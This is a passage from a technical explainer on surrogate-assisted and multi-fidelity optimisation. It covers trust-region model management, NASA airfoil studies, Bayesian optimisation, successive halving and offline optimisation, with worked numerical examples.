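| Radius | Proposed x | Predicted score | Reference score | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | −9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 3 | 3 | −4.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 9 | 0.67 | Accept, keep the radius |

The first proposal overshoots the reference's minimum and lands on the other side, where the reference value is the same as at the start. After the radius is halved, the corrected model's best permitted design is x = 3, the reference's minimum. The reference's slope there is zero, so the next corrected model also has its minimum at 3 and the search stops. The prediction for the accepted step was still too low by 4.5, but the step reached the minimum anyway.

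At x = 3 the goal's score is 1, and the best available is 0, at x = 4. The method cannot detect this difference and would stop at 3 however many more times the team ran the reference. With a different goal, the outcome could be worse than the start. If the goal were (x + 1)², the same accepted step would raise its score from 1 to 16, while the reference score would still improve by 9.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

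Shrinking the radius works because the two models have the same score and slope at the current design. In the example, the corrected model differs from the reference by ½x² and predicts a gain of 6x − ½x², so the error is a small fraction of the predicted gain when x is small. A step of 0.6 would have achieved 95 per cent of the predicted improvement, compared with 67 per cent for a step of 3 and none for a step of 6. If only the scores matched, the cheap model might slope the wrong way, and even a tiny step could make the design worse.

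Alexandrov and colleagues use this property to extend a theorem that Michael Powell proved in 1975 for quadratic models. From any starting design, the search approaches a stationary point of the reference, where the slope is zero and no small change to any variable gives a first-order improvement. The theorem has these conditions:

- The reference has a lowest possible score, and its slope changes smoothly.
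- The curvature of the corrected models stays within a fixed limit.
- Each round's search achieves at least a fixed fraction of the improvement that a simple downhill step would predict.

With the acceptance rule above, the theorem guarantees that some of the designs visited have a slope as close to zero as desired. If the method accepts only steps that achieve at least a fixed share of the predicted gain, the slope goes to zero along the whole sequence of designs.

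The cheap model doesn't otherwise have to resemble the reference. With a poor model, the search has to take short steps, and at worst the method needs a new reference run for each step, as an ordinary optimiser does. The theorem therefore guarantees where the search ends up, but not how much computation the method saves.

It also covers only problems without constraints, whereas a real wing has to meet limits on lift, stress and much else. Later versions allow constraints, but *Exploring Multi-Fidelity Aeroelastic Tailoring* (2024) reports a lack of methods that can handle many constraints without merging them into a few combined measures.

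### Additive corrections, multiplicative corrections and space mapping

An additive correction suits a cheap model that is wrong by roughly the same amount everywhere. If the model is wrong by roughly the same percentage everywhere, a multiplicative correction may stay accurate farther from the current design. To build it, engineers calculate the ratio of the reference score to the cheap model's score at the current design, and the slope of that ratio. They then multiply the cheap model's score by the straight line that these two values define.

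In the example, the ratio at x = 0 is 18 and its slope is 24, so the corrected model is (18 + 24x) × ½(x − 1)². A downhill search from 0 leads to x = 1. The predicted gain is 9 and the actual gain is 5, so the method accepts the step. But the cheap model's score at x = 1 is zero, so computing the next ratio would require dividing by zero. Drag coefficients stay above zero, so this problem doesn't arise in most aerodynamic work.

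Space mapping changes the cheap model's input instead of its output. It suits a model that has the right shape but is shifted along the input. In the example, replacing x with x − 2 turns the cheap model into ½(x − 3)², which has its minimum where the reference does. The scores are still half the reference's, but that doesn't affect which design is best.

Engineers have to estimate the shift from reference runs, and one score may not be enough. The reference score at x = 0 is 9, but the cheap model gives 9 at both −3.24 and 5.24, which imply shifts in opposite directions. A mapped model may also not match the reference's slope, so the convergence theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. *Constrained multifidelity optimization using model calibration* (March and Willcox, 2012) describes one solution, which is to use the mapped model inside a search method with its own convergence guarantee.

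### NASA's wing and airfoil studies

NASA researchers first tried the method on a three-dimensional wing and a two-dimensional airfoil, or wing cross-section. The reference and the cheap model both solved the Euler equations, which describe airflow without viscosity, but the cheap model used a coarser grid. The researchers combined model management with three optimisation algorithms, and each combination needed about a third as many reference evaluations as optimising on the reference alone.

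A coarse grid still represents the same physics as a fine one. Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, chose a harder case, an airfoil with a separate flap at three quarters of the speed of sound. Viscosity matters a great deal there, but their cheap model, the Euler equations, omits it. They used RANS, which includes viscosity, as the reference. They tried to reduce drag by changing the airfoil's angle to the oncoming air and the flap's vertical position.

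Over the range studied, the cheap model's drag tended to fall where the reference's drag rose, so an optimiser using only the cheap model would have gone the wrong way. A multiplicative correction at the starting design reversed the cheap model's trend. The first search on the corrected model came close to the reference's best design, and the next round reached it.

| | Conventional optimiser on RANS | Trust-region method |
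|---|---|---|
| RANS scores computed | 14 | 3 |
| RANS slopes computed | 13 | 3 |
| Euler scores computed | none | 19 |
| Euler slopes computed | none | 9 |
| Total time | about 12 hours | about 2.4 hours |

According to RANS, the drag coefficient fell by about 13 per cent, from 0.0171 to 0.0148. Most of the time saved came from avoiding RANS runs, which took about 21 minutes for a score and 21 to 42 minutes for a slope, while an Euler score took 23 seconds.

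The fivefold saving surprised the researchers, who had chosen the pair of models as a likely worst case. They were cautious about larger problems because this one had only two variables. Still, the result shows that a cheap model can be useful even when its own optimum is in the wrong place, provided the reference supplies accurate slopes.

### Neural networks inside a trust region

The cheap model can also be a learned surrogate. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) uses the same cycle of accepting or rejecting steps and shrinking the trust region, with a surrogate fitted to data. However, a learned model may not meet the theorem's condition on slopes, because a network can predict scores accurately and still get the slopes badly wrong.

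Suppose a network's predictions equal (x − 3)² + 0.01 sin(100x). Its error is never more than 0.01, but the error's slope can be as large as 1. The network therefore has about sixteen false local minima between 2.5 and 3.5. A downhill search taking small steps from x = 0 would stop at about 2.51, where R is 0.24. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) warns of these false minima, and *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (2025) notes that keeping a surrogate's pointwise error small doesn't guarantee a small error in the solutions it leads to. Both train networks on the reference's slopes as well as its outputs.

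Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, measured how such errors affect a search. They created 117 problems from 13 standard test functions by varying the number of variables and the starting point. Their basic optimiser estimated slopes by changing one variable at a time. They added a small network, trained on the points the search had already evaluated, in two ways. First, they used it to propose new points, which they checked for improvement on the true function. Second, they replaced the optimiser's slope estimates with the network's.

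| Method | Problems solved to high accuracy, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| Basic optimiser | 67 |
| Basic optimiser, network proposes points | 84 |
| Basic optimiser, network supplies slopes | 65 |
| Trust-region solver with quadratic models | 88 |
| The same solver, network proposes points | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA, a published trust-region solver | 103 |

The same kind of network helped when it proposed steps and the true function checked them, but using it to supply the slopes gave slightly worse results than using no network. Training on slopes was important even for proposing steps. Without it, the share of proposed steps that passed the check fell from 70 to 15 per cent.

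Shrinking the region reduced the network's slope error but did not eliminate it. Within a radius of 3.2, the error was typically larger than the slope itself. Shrinking the radius about sevenfold, to 0.01, only reduced the error from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent. The theorem requires the slope error to be zero at the current design. An additive correction would make it zero there, if the reference's slope can be computed.

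Adding the network did not improve the solver that already fitted quadratics to the same points. This is a reason not to use a neural surrogate just because it is more flexible. But the test was hard for networks because they learned only from the current search, whereas an aerodynamic surrogate may start with data from hundreds of earlier simulations.

*Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (Klein and Ohlberger, 2025) uses three levels of model. The top level, which serves as the reference, is a detailed simulation of a process that changes over time, such as the spread of heat. The middle level is a reduced model, which solves the same equations using a small set of patterns extracted from earlier detailed simulations. The bottom level is a learned model that approximates the reduced model. Most of the inner search uses the learned model,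 and switches to the reduced model when it stops making progress.

The learned model plays no part in accepting or rejecting designs. Klein and Ohlberger derived a limit on its error, but calculating that limit during the search could cancel out the model's speed advantage. They do calculate an error limit for the reduced model, based on how well its solution satisfies the original equations. If even the best score within that limit isn't good enough, the algorithm rejects the design without running the detailed simulation. The algorithm can get stuck rejecting one design after another, but if it stops, its answer is a stationary point of the detailed simulation to within a set tolerance.

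### When the reference has no slopes

NASA's flow solver could compute slopes directly, but many simulators can't. Engineers can instead estimate the slopes by changing each variable a little in turn and rerunning the simulation. DrivAerML has 16 shape parameters, so this would take 16 extra runs at every new design. At about 40 hours per run, they would take nearly four weeks on the same machine.

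March and Willcox avoid these extra runs by fitting a smooth surface to the differences between the cheap model and the reference at designs near the current one. They add this surface to the cheap model to get the surrogate. They choose the designs so that the error in the surrogate's slope is at most a constant times the trust region's radius. The surrogate's slope therefore approaches the reference's as the radius shrinks, without anyone having to compute the reference's slope.

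March and Willcox tested the method on a supersonic airfoil with 11 variables, using a panel method as the cheap model and an Euler solver as the reference. NASA's flap study had treated that type of solver as the cheap model. Their method took about 80 reference runs on average to minimise drag. A trust-region method that estimated slopes from small changes took 109, and a standard optimiser without a cheap model took 359, excluding the many attempts in which it failed. When March and Willcox added a limit on drag and maximised the ratio of lift to drag instead, the two trust-region methods needed similar numbers of runs. The main benefit of their method is that it doesn't depend on slope estimates that may be unreliable.

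*A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates* (Booker, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) goes further, with a method that requires no accuracy from the surrogate. The method searches a grid of designs, using the surrogate to pick promising points and accepting any that score better on the reference. If none does, it tests the neighbours of the current design in every coordinate direction, and if none of those is better, it halves the grid spacing. These neighbour tests guarantee that the search approaches a stationary point of a smooth reference, even if the surrogate's picks are useless.

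The guarantee can require a lot of computing time. Booker and colleagues' main example was a helicopter rotor blade with 31 variables, where one unsuccessful round of neighbour tests takes up to 62 simulations of about 20 minutes each. In some of their searches, 60 per cent of the simulations failed to return a score, about the same share as in WingBench. They treated those designs as infinitely bad and had the surrogate suggest three designs at a time, so that at least one was more likely to get a score.

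### Noise in the reference

Noise makes slopes harder to estimate and can also make the acceptance test give the wrong result. Since each DrivAerML drag coefficient is uncertain by about 0.0015, the difference between two cars could be wrong by as much as 0.003. If the surrogate predicts an improvement of 0.002, one run on each car can't show whether that improvement is real. The problem gets worse as the radius shrinks, because predicted improvements shrink while the noise stays the same.

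A lucky run can also slow the search after the method has accepted the design. Suppose a car's true simulated drag is 0.260 but its run gives 0.257. A later car with a true simulated drag of 0.258 is better, but the method will reject it unless its run is lucky too. Running the current design again before each comparison reduces this risk.

The right remedy depends on the source of the noise. Repeated runs average out noise from random sampling. *Adaptive Sampling-Based Bi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method for Derivative-Free Stochastic Optimization* (2024) uses a trust region with two levels of model and adaptive sampling, which varies the number of runs as the search proceeds. But if the noise comes from a solver that stops before its solution has fully settled, rerunning it with the same settings may give the same wrong number. Fitting a smooth surface through several nearby designs,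 as March and Willcox do, can average out some of this error.

A better surrogate may not help if noise has disabled the acceptance test. On an inventory model that relied on random sampling, Bian and Xie found that repairing the test reduced the cost by 10.40 units and adding the neural surrogate reduced it by 0.00.

### Local optima

A stationary point may be far from the best design. If the reference has two local minima, a trust-region search normally ends at one near its start, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the lower of the two. Running the reference can show that a design is better than its predecessor, but it gives no information about regions where nobody has run it.

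A smooth surrogate can sometimes help the search escape a shallow local minimum. March and Willcox point out that their method may move away from a starting design that is already a local minimum if the surrogate doesn't reproduce that minimum and a lower score lies beyond it. Teams can't rely on this, so they often repeat the search from several starting designs, which multiplies the number of reference runs.

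Booker and colleagues instead use some of the runs for exploration. Their surrogate is a statistical model that estimates both a design's score and the uncertainty in that estimate. In one version of their search, they choose some new designs for their good predicted scores and others for their high uncertainty. Choosing only by predicted score can miss a better region elsewhere, while choosing only by uncertainty maps the whole space but is slow to settle on a design.

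## Choosing which model to query: multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation and staged screening

A team can decide before every evaluation which candidate to test and which model to test it on, instead of following a trust-region method's fixed routine. It can then spread its reference runs over the whole design space, which makes the search less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

Peherstorfer and colleagues identify three ways to combine models: adaptation, fusion and filtering. Adaptation uses reference results to correct the fast model during the search, as trust-region methods do. Fusion combines the outputs of both models into one estimate. Filtering uses the fast model to decide when to run the reference.

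Fusion is easiest to see when the aim is an average, such as a car's mean drag over many wind conditions. The team runs both models under a few conditions and the cheap model alone under many more. It takes the reference's average over the few conditions and adds a multiple of the difference between the cheap model's two averages. If the few conditions happened to be unusually windy, this removes most of the effect. Let r be the correlation between the two models' outputs and c the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of a reference run. With the best split of the budget, the variance of the estimate is

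(√(1 − r²) + r√c)²

times what the same budget would achieve with reference runs alone. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.01, this is 0.28, as if the team could afford 3.6 times as many reference runs. If r is 0.5, it is 0.84. The correlation and the cost therefore determine how much the cheap model helps with an average. They are a much poorer guide when the aim is to find the best candidate.

### Gaussian processes and the link between two models

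Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next evaluation, and refits it with the new result. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the candidates' unknown scores as jointly normal and assumes that similar candidates have strongly correlated scores. It produces a predicted score and a standard deviation for each candidate.

Suppose every score has mean 0 and variance 1 before any runs, and one candidate then scores y. If a second candidate's score has correlation k with the first, its predicted score becomes ky, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). If k is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.44. If k is 0.1, as it might be for a very different candidate, the standard deviation falls only to 0.99.

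In 2000, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a simple link between a cheap model and an expensive one:

reference(x) = ρ × cheap(x) + δ(x)

Here ρ is a scaling factor and δ is the discrepancy that remains after scaling. *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to fit the link. One Gaussian process models the low-fidelity scores, and a second models the discrepancy, using the reference scores minus ρ times the first model's predictions. The link combines the multiplicative and additive corrections of trust-region methods, but here they are fitted to reference runs from across the whole design space.

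Suppose a coarse simulation gives three cars drag coefficients of 0.240, 0.260 and 0.280, and the reference gives 0.262, 0.283 and 0.306. With ρ at 1.1, the discrepancies are −0.002, −0.003 and −0.002. For a fourth car with a coarse result of 0.250, the predicted reference result is about 0.273. Three reference runs can be enough because the discrepancy hardly varies, even though the drag does. If the discrepancy were as irregular as the drag, the team would need about as many reference runs as it would without the coarse simulation.

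The uncertainty also has two parts:

variance of the prediction = ρ² × variance of the cheap score + variance of the discrepancy

If the standard deviation is 0.001 for the low-fidelity score and 0.004 for the discrepancy between the two models, the prediction's standard deviation is about 0.0041. Unlimited low-fidelity runs would lower it only to 0.004. Only reference runs can reduce the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the discrepancy.

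### What a run is worth for its cost

Suppose higher scores are better and design A is known to score 0 on the reference. Design B's predicted score is also 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If a team runs the reference on B and keeps the better design, it gains 0.40 on average. If the low-fidelity model's score for B has a correlation of 0.7 with the reference score, running that model instead gains 0.28 on average. If that run uses a tenth of the compute, it gains seven times as much per unit of compute. If the low-fidelity model always returns the same score for B, repeating the run adds nothing, so the next run on B should use the reference.

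An acquisition function performs this kind of calculation for every pair of candidate and model, and the optimiser runs the pair with the highest value. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types. Augmented expected improvement multiplies the expected improvement by the correlation with the reference and divides by the relative computing time, much as in the example. The knowledge gradient estimates how much one more run would raise the best predicted reference score. Max-value entropy search estimates how much a run would reduce uncertainty about the best attainable score.

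All of these depend on the correlation the statistical model inferred. If the low-fidelity score for B were unrelated to its reference score, the low-fidelity run would gain nothing, but the calculation would still favour it.

### MF-GP-UCB step by step

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, developed a method, MF-GP-UCB, that replaces the calculation of value per unit cost with upper bounds and a threshold. With two models, one round goes as follows:

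1. Fit one Gaussian process to the cheap results and a separate one to the reference results.
2. For each candidate, calculate an upper bound on its reference score from the reference results, by adding a margin (a multiple of the standard deviation) to the prediction.
3. Calculate another upper bound from the cheap results, adding both a margin and ζ, the largest possible difference between the two models at any candidate.
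4. Keep the lower of the two bounds, and choose the candidate for which it is highest.
5. If the cheap model's margin for that candidate is at least a threshold γ, run the cheap model. Otherwise run the reference.

The threshold γ accounts for how much computation each model takes. If low-fidelity runs take very little, a low threshold makes sense, because the team can learn nearly everything it can from the low-fidelity model before using the reference.

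Take three candidates, with ζ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3. Nobody has run the reference yet, so its upper bound is a loose 8 for all three, and the bounds from the cheap model are lower:

| Candidate | Cheap prediction | Margin | Upper bound, including ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| B | 5.4 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

B has the highest bound and a wide margin, so the method runs the cheap model on it. Suppose this changes B's prediction to 5.2 and its margin to 0.1, which lowers its bound to 5.8. A now has the highest bound, and its margin is below the threshold, so the method runs the reference on A and gets 6.1. If the bounds are right, neither B nor C can beat that, and the search has found the best candidate with one reference run.

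Kandasamy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a problem with one design variable. It found the maximum by its fourteenth step, using four reference runs. Much later it tried a distant candidate, but only on the low-fidelity model. Kandasamy and colleagues also prove that most reference runs go to candidates whose low-fidelity scores are within ζ + 3γ of the best reference score. When the low-fidelity model closely matches the reference, few candidates qualify, and the upper bound on regret is lower than for a search that uses only the reference.

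The proof requires the team to know ζ in advance, which is hard. If C's reference score were 7.0, the models would differ by 3.0 on C, and the method would have discarded the best candidate without running the reference on it. Setting ζ to 3.0 would prevent this, but the team could no longer use the low-fidelity results to rule out B or C, and would have to run the reference on all three candidates.

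Lu and colleagues point out that a single limit is too cautious where the models agree well, and that fitting the models separately ignores their correlation. Their algorithm combines upper bounds with linked Gaussian processes. Manoj and colleagues also use this correlation, and when ζ is unknown they estimate it at each candidate from the difference between the two models' predictions. That estimate is least reliable where the team has run the reference least, and a large difference could go unnoticed there.

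### Successive halving

Staged screening needs no statistical model. Successive halving tests many candidates on a small budget, keeps the best fraction, and gives the survivors a larger budget. It suits problems where a partial run already gives a score, such as training a neural network for a few passes over its data. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a schedule that keeps a third at each stage, despite the method's name:

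| Stage | Candidates | Cost of each | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with 6,561 for running all 81 candidates in full. If survivors can resume from where they stopped, the total falls to 297.

The method discards candidates that start slowly. Suppose one network setting reaches 60 per cent accuracy after 1 unit of training but levels off at 75. Another would reach only 35 per cent after 1 unit, but 64 after 9, 78 after 27 and 88 after the full 81. If 27 other settings are above 35 per cent at the first cut, the method drops the slower one after 1 unit. That setting cannot return at a later stage, and the final full-length run gives no information about it.

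Random noise in the early scores is a smaller problem than slow starters. If early and final scores are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.5, the candidate with the best final score has about an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first cut, because its early score only has to be in the top third. A slow starter is harder to catch because the trait that makes it good in the end also lowers its early score, so repeating the short run would produce the same result.

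*An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) describes the choice this forces on users. With a fixed total budget, starting many candidates on small budgets can eliminate good ones early, while starting fewer on larger budgets can waste computation on poor ones. *Hyperband* (2016) avoids choosing by running several schedules. With the same maximum of 81 units per candidate, the five schedules begin with:

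- 81 candidates at 1 unit each
- 34 at 3 units
- 15 at 9 units
- 8 at 27 units
- 5 at 81 units, with no early elimination

The slow starter would probably survive in the fourth schedule if it were among the eight candidates drawn. Running all five schedules takes almost five times as much computation as running the first alone. On many tasks in the *Hyperband* experiments, running only the first schedule would have been the best choice, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

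### Short training runs for large models

Developers of neural networks face this problem when they choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. One full training run of a large model can use much of the budget, so they compare settings using shorter runs, less data or smaller models.

There is fairly good evidence that rankings from shorter runs of the same model carry over to full runs. *Hyperband* reports that stopping neural networks early was generally safe. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) uses short runs more cautiously. Its method, PriMO, starts with a form of successive halving, but only full-length results go into the Gaussian process that chooses later settings. PriMO also uses experts' guesses about good settings, giving them less weight as results come in. On eight deep-learning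 benchmarks, with a budget equal to 20 full training runs, it did better overall than earlier methods. Using short runs only at the start also worked better overall than using them throughout. PriMO kept its lead over earlier methods when tuning OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, for three objectives at once.

A low-fidelity model can rank candidates well overall and still have a different optimum from the high-fidelity model. Kandasamy and colleagues tuned a statistical estimator's smoothing parameter on 300 data points and on 3,000. The two performance curves were similar but peaked at different values. The small dataset was useful for ruling out bad values, but choosing among the good ones still required the full dataset.

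These experiments mostly shorten training or reduce the data. A developer who tunes a small model in order to train a model hundreds of times larger also has to assume that the best settings don't change with size, and the experiments are only indirect evidence for that. The developer can test the assumption by comparing the leading settings at several intermediate sizes, but the last step up to the full model is still an extrapolation.

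### Fifteen surrogates on nine tasks

*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Gaussian processes are the right statistical model by comparing four kinds of them with eleven transfer-learning surrogates. Each surrogate uses one small neural network to learn from the plentiful low-fidelity scores and a second to learn the correction needed to predict the reference. This resembles Kennedy and O'Hagan's link, except that the correction can depend on the low-fidelity prediction in any way the network can learn.

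Four of the nine tasks used artificial functions: two versions of the Branin function, which has two variables, and two of the Park function, which has four. The other five used existing data on molecules and materials. In one of these, on porous materials that separate xenon from krypton, the reference was a detailed simulation. In the other four, the reference was a laboratory measurement and the low-fidelity model was a calculation. Every surrogate had the same budget and alternated between low-fidelity and reference runs on a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random starts.

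| Task | R² between cheap and reference scores | Regret, standard Gaussian process | Regret, best transfer-learning surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, good cheap model | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Branin, poor cheap model | 0.56 | 0.05 | 1.24 |
| Xenon–krypton separation | 0.98 | 6.55 | 0.41 |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Polarisability of molecules | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
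| Organic solar cells | 0.02 | 3.09 | 1.89 |
| Electronic band gap | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The units differ between tasks, so regrets can be compared only within a row. On the Park functions, almost every method quickly reached a regret near zero. The standard Gaussian process beat all the others on the smooth Branin functions but came last or nearly last on the first four chemistry tasks. On band gaps, the difference was too small to matter, partly because many compounds were close to the target.

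Lee and colleagues suggest that the standard kernel assumes the scores vary equally smoothly everywhere, which fits Branin but not molecules. The solar-cell result supports this explanation. The low-fidelity scores there contained almost no information about the reference, so the networks must have won mainly by modelling the molecules better. The comparison in the last column favours the networks, since it sets the best of eleven against a single competitor. But the three more elaborate Gaussian processes also had regrets of 4.9 to 6.0 on xenon–krypton separation.

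Two models can be highly correlated across all candidates and still disagree about the best ones. Lee and colleagues tested plain filtering, which ranks every candidate by its low-fidelity score and runs the reference on the top ones. On the two tasks with the highest correlations, it left a regret of at most 0.09 for polarisability but 4.52 for xenon–krypton separation, even though the two models' rankings of the 608 materials in the separation task had a correlation of 0.998. Only two of those materials were within 1 per cent of the best, so a few swapped places near the top were enough for filtering to miss both.

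To separate overall R² from top-ten overlap, Lee and colleagues built artificial low-fidelity models for the polarisability task by altering another model's predictions. Adding errors throughout the predictions lowered the overall R², while demoting only the top-ranked molecules lowered the overlap between the low-fidelity and reference top tens. This produced 126 conditions, with R² from about 0.1 to 0.9 and top-ten overlap from none to complete.

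The transfer-learning surrogates reduced regret faster than the standard Gaussian process in all 126 conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 120. By the end of the budget, they had lower regret in 81 conditions, and both methods had reached zero regret in the other 45. Their lead grew steeply as the top-ten overlap fell, but hardly changed with R² when the overlap stayed the same. Against the best of the more elaborate Gaussian processes, the final difference was typically near zero, though the transfer-learning surrogates still reduced regret significantly faster in 101 conditions. The grid covers one set of molecules and invented errors, so it is better evidence of why the surrogates differ than of how much they would differ elsewhere.

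On all nine tasks, surrogates with better-calibrated uncertainty tended to have higher regret. This goes against a common argument for Gaussian processes, that their uncertainty estimates help guide exploration. On xenon–krypton separation, one network's regret was 0.88 when the search tested the candidates with the best predictions, and 6.13 when it also used the network's uncertainty to explore. However, Thompson sampling, an exploration method that picks candidates by drawing a random plausible version of the scores, improved all eleven networks on two other chemistry tasks. The networks' uncertainty also came from the part trained on low-fidelity scores, so it may not have included uncertainty about the correction. The experiment is better evidence against exploring with that kind of estimate than against exploration in general.

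Networks also take less computation to fit than exact Gaussian processes once there are more than about 66 results. Doubling the data doubles the computation for a network but multiplies it by eight for an exact Gaussian process. The saving matters when there are thousands of results from fast models, but much less when each evaluation is slow. In one of Basu and colleagues' benchmarks, choosing the next setting took about 10 seconds, while training the language model took about 8,300.

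Lee and colleagues used fixed pools of candidates and only two models, and did not let the surrogates choose when to run the reference. Their results therefore concern how to predict the reference score. They did not test whether the same surrogates would allocate a compute budget well.

### When the cheap source misleads

A search that uses a poor low-fidelity model can do worse than one that uses only the reference model. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, using a six-variable test function as the reference and a low-fidelity source whose runs each took a fifth as much of the budget. When the source was a biased version of the reference function, max-value entropy search found good candidates faster than a search using the reference alone. With an unrelated function as the source, it never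 caught up with the reference-only search. They think too much of the budget went on establishing that the two functions were unrelated. Even when a run of the unrelated source took 80 per cent as much of the budget as a reference run, 82 per cent of the budget went to that source.

Their safeguard, called rMFBO, keeps a second, cautious search going alongside the multi-fidelity one. In each round, the cautious search names the candidate it would run on the reference next. The program accepts the multi-fidelity search's proposal only if it meets two conditions:

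- The linked model is already fairly sure of the reference score of the cautious search's candidate.
- The proposed run would give enough information about the best reference score for its cost.

Otherwise the program runs the reference on the cautious candidate. When it accepts the proposal, it gives the cautious search the linked model's prediction in place of a reference result so both searches can continue.

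Mikkola and colleagues prove that if the team does one extra reference run, the final regret will, with a probability the user can set, exceed that of a reference-only search by at most a small amount. In practice the guarantee is useful only for the first few rounds, because the permitted excess grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the linked model correctly describes how the sources are related, which is doubtful when a source is misleading.

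The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In a test with three cheap sources, one of them unrelated to the six-variable reference, the unprotected methods made about 40 per cent of their queries to sources that were irrelevant or not worth querying. The protected methods mostly avoided such queries. The safeguard sometimes made the search less effective when the cheap source was good. Mikkola and colleagues tuned a prediction program that combines 100 decision trees, using a version with 10 trees as the cheap source. With one acquisition function, the protected search stayed close to the unprotected one, but with another it fell behind in the second half of the budget.

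Whether a source is misleading also depends on the statistical model. In one test, the low-fidelity source was the reference with its sign reversed. The model could represent only positive relations between sources, so it treated the best candidates as the worst. Kennedy and O'Hagan's link with ρ = −1 would have made the same source perfectly informative.

Hossen, Javidian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors*, try to prevent such mistakes by learning what causes what. Their method, RESCUE, uses existing records to build a causal graph connecting a system's settings, intermediate measurements and final scores. It uses the graph to estimate the effect of changing a setting, rather than relying on which settings accompanied good scores in the past. These estimates become the Gaussian process's starting predictions. RESCUE then picks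 the setting and model with the highest expected gain relative to the resources the evaluation uses.

One test problem was to tune 26 navigation settings for a wheeled robot that had to get through a space with obstacles and narrow passages. The lower-fidelity sources were the same robot in an open space and a computer simulation. Results from the open space could easily mislead a search, since settings that make the robot fast there may make it collide elsewhere. RESCUE had lower regret than three other methods on this problem and on others from healthcare and machine learning. It also proposed fewer settings that broke limits such as the one on collision risk. On two small artificial problems, it did about as well as the strongest alternatives.

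Hossen and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that doesn't grow with the bias of the low-fidelity sources. But the bound includes the error of the causal estimates in every round, and the proof assumes that this error doesn't depend on the bias. RESCUE therefore relies on the accuracy of the causal graph instead of the low-fidelity source. Hossen and colleagues warn that a wrong graph can misdirect the search, and recommend keeping the Gaussian process flexible enough to fit data that contradict the graph.

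### When the search can never query the top level

These safeguards all rely on running the reference from time to time. In chemistry, the level that matters most is often a laboratory experiment, which is too expensive to include in the search. Chemists therefore search with simulations and send only the best few candidates to the laboratory at the end. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Sutter, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach. The best simulation corresponds to R, and the laboratory result is much closer to G.

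Without laboratory results, a model using Kennedy and O'Hagan's link cannot learn the discrepancy, so its estimate stays at zero. It then predicts each laboratory result as ρ times the simulated score, so for any positive ρ its best candidate is the same as the simulation's. Sutter and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the laboratory result is the sum of a part that affects the simulations and an independent part that doesn't. If the second part changes which candidate is best, regret levels off above zero, even with unlimited simulations and exact knowledge of how the levels are correlated.

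Their remedy is to use laboratory results from earlier projects. In one benchmark, on the energy of dissolving molecules, a language model turns a short description of each project, such as a note that the molecules are non-polar and interact weakly, into a list of numbers. A neural network learns from these numbers how the discrepancies in different projects are related. The method lowered total regret over the search on several benchmarks. It can correct the simulation's errors only as far as they resemble errors that earlier experiments exposed.

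## Limiting the search when the expensive computation cannot be run

Trust regions and multi-fidelity searches correct the surrogate with new reference runs. Sometimes a team can make no new runs before it has to choose, and has only a fixed list of past designs with their reference scores, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N). In offline optimisation, the team fits a surrogate to this list and uses it to pick one new design or a small batch. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, point out that synthesising a protein for every query is expensive and that testing untried aircraft designs is dangerous, while records of past experiments are often plentiful. Developers who train a language model against a fixed reward model are in much the same position, as is a controller that must act before a slower computation can finish.

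Without new reference runs, the team has to decide in advance how far the search may go, or change the scores so that the search is less likely to move away from the training data.

### Why a good fit is not enough

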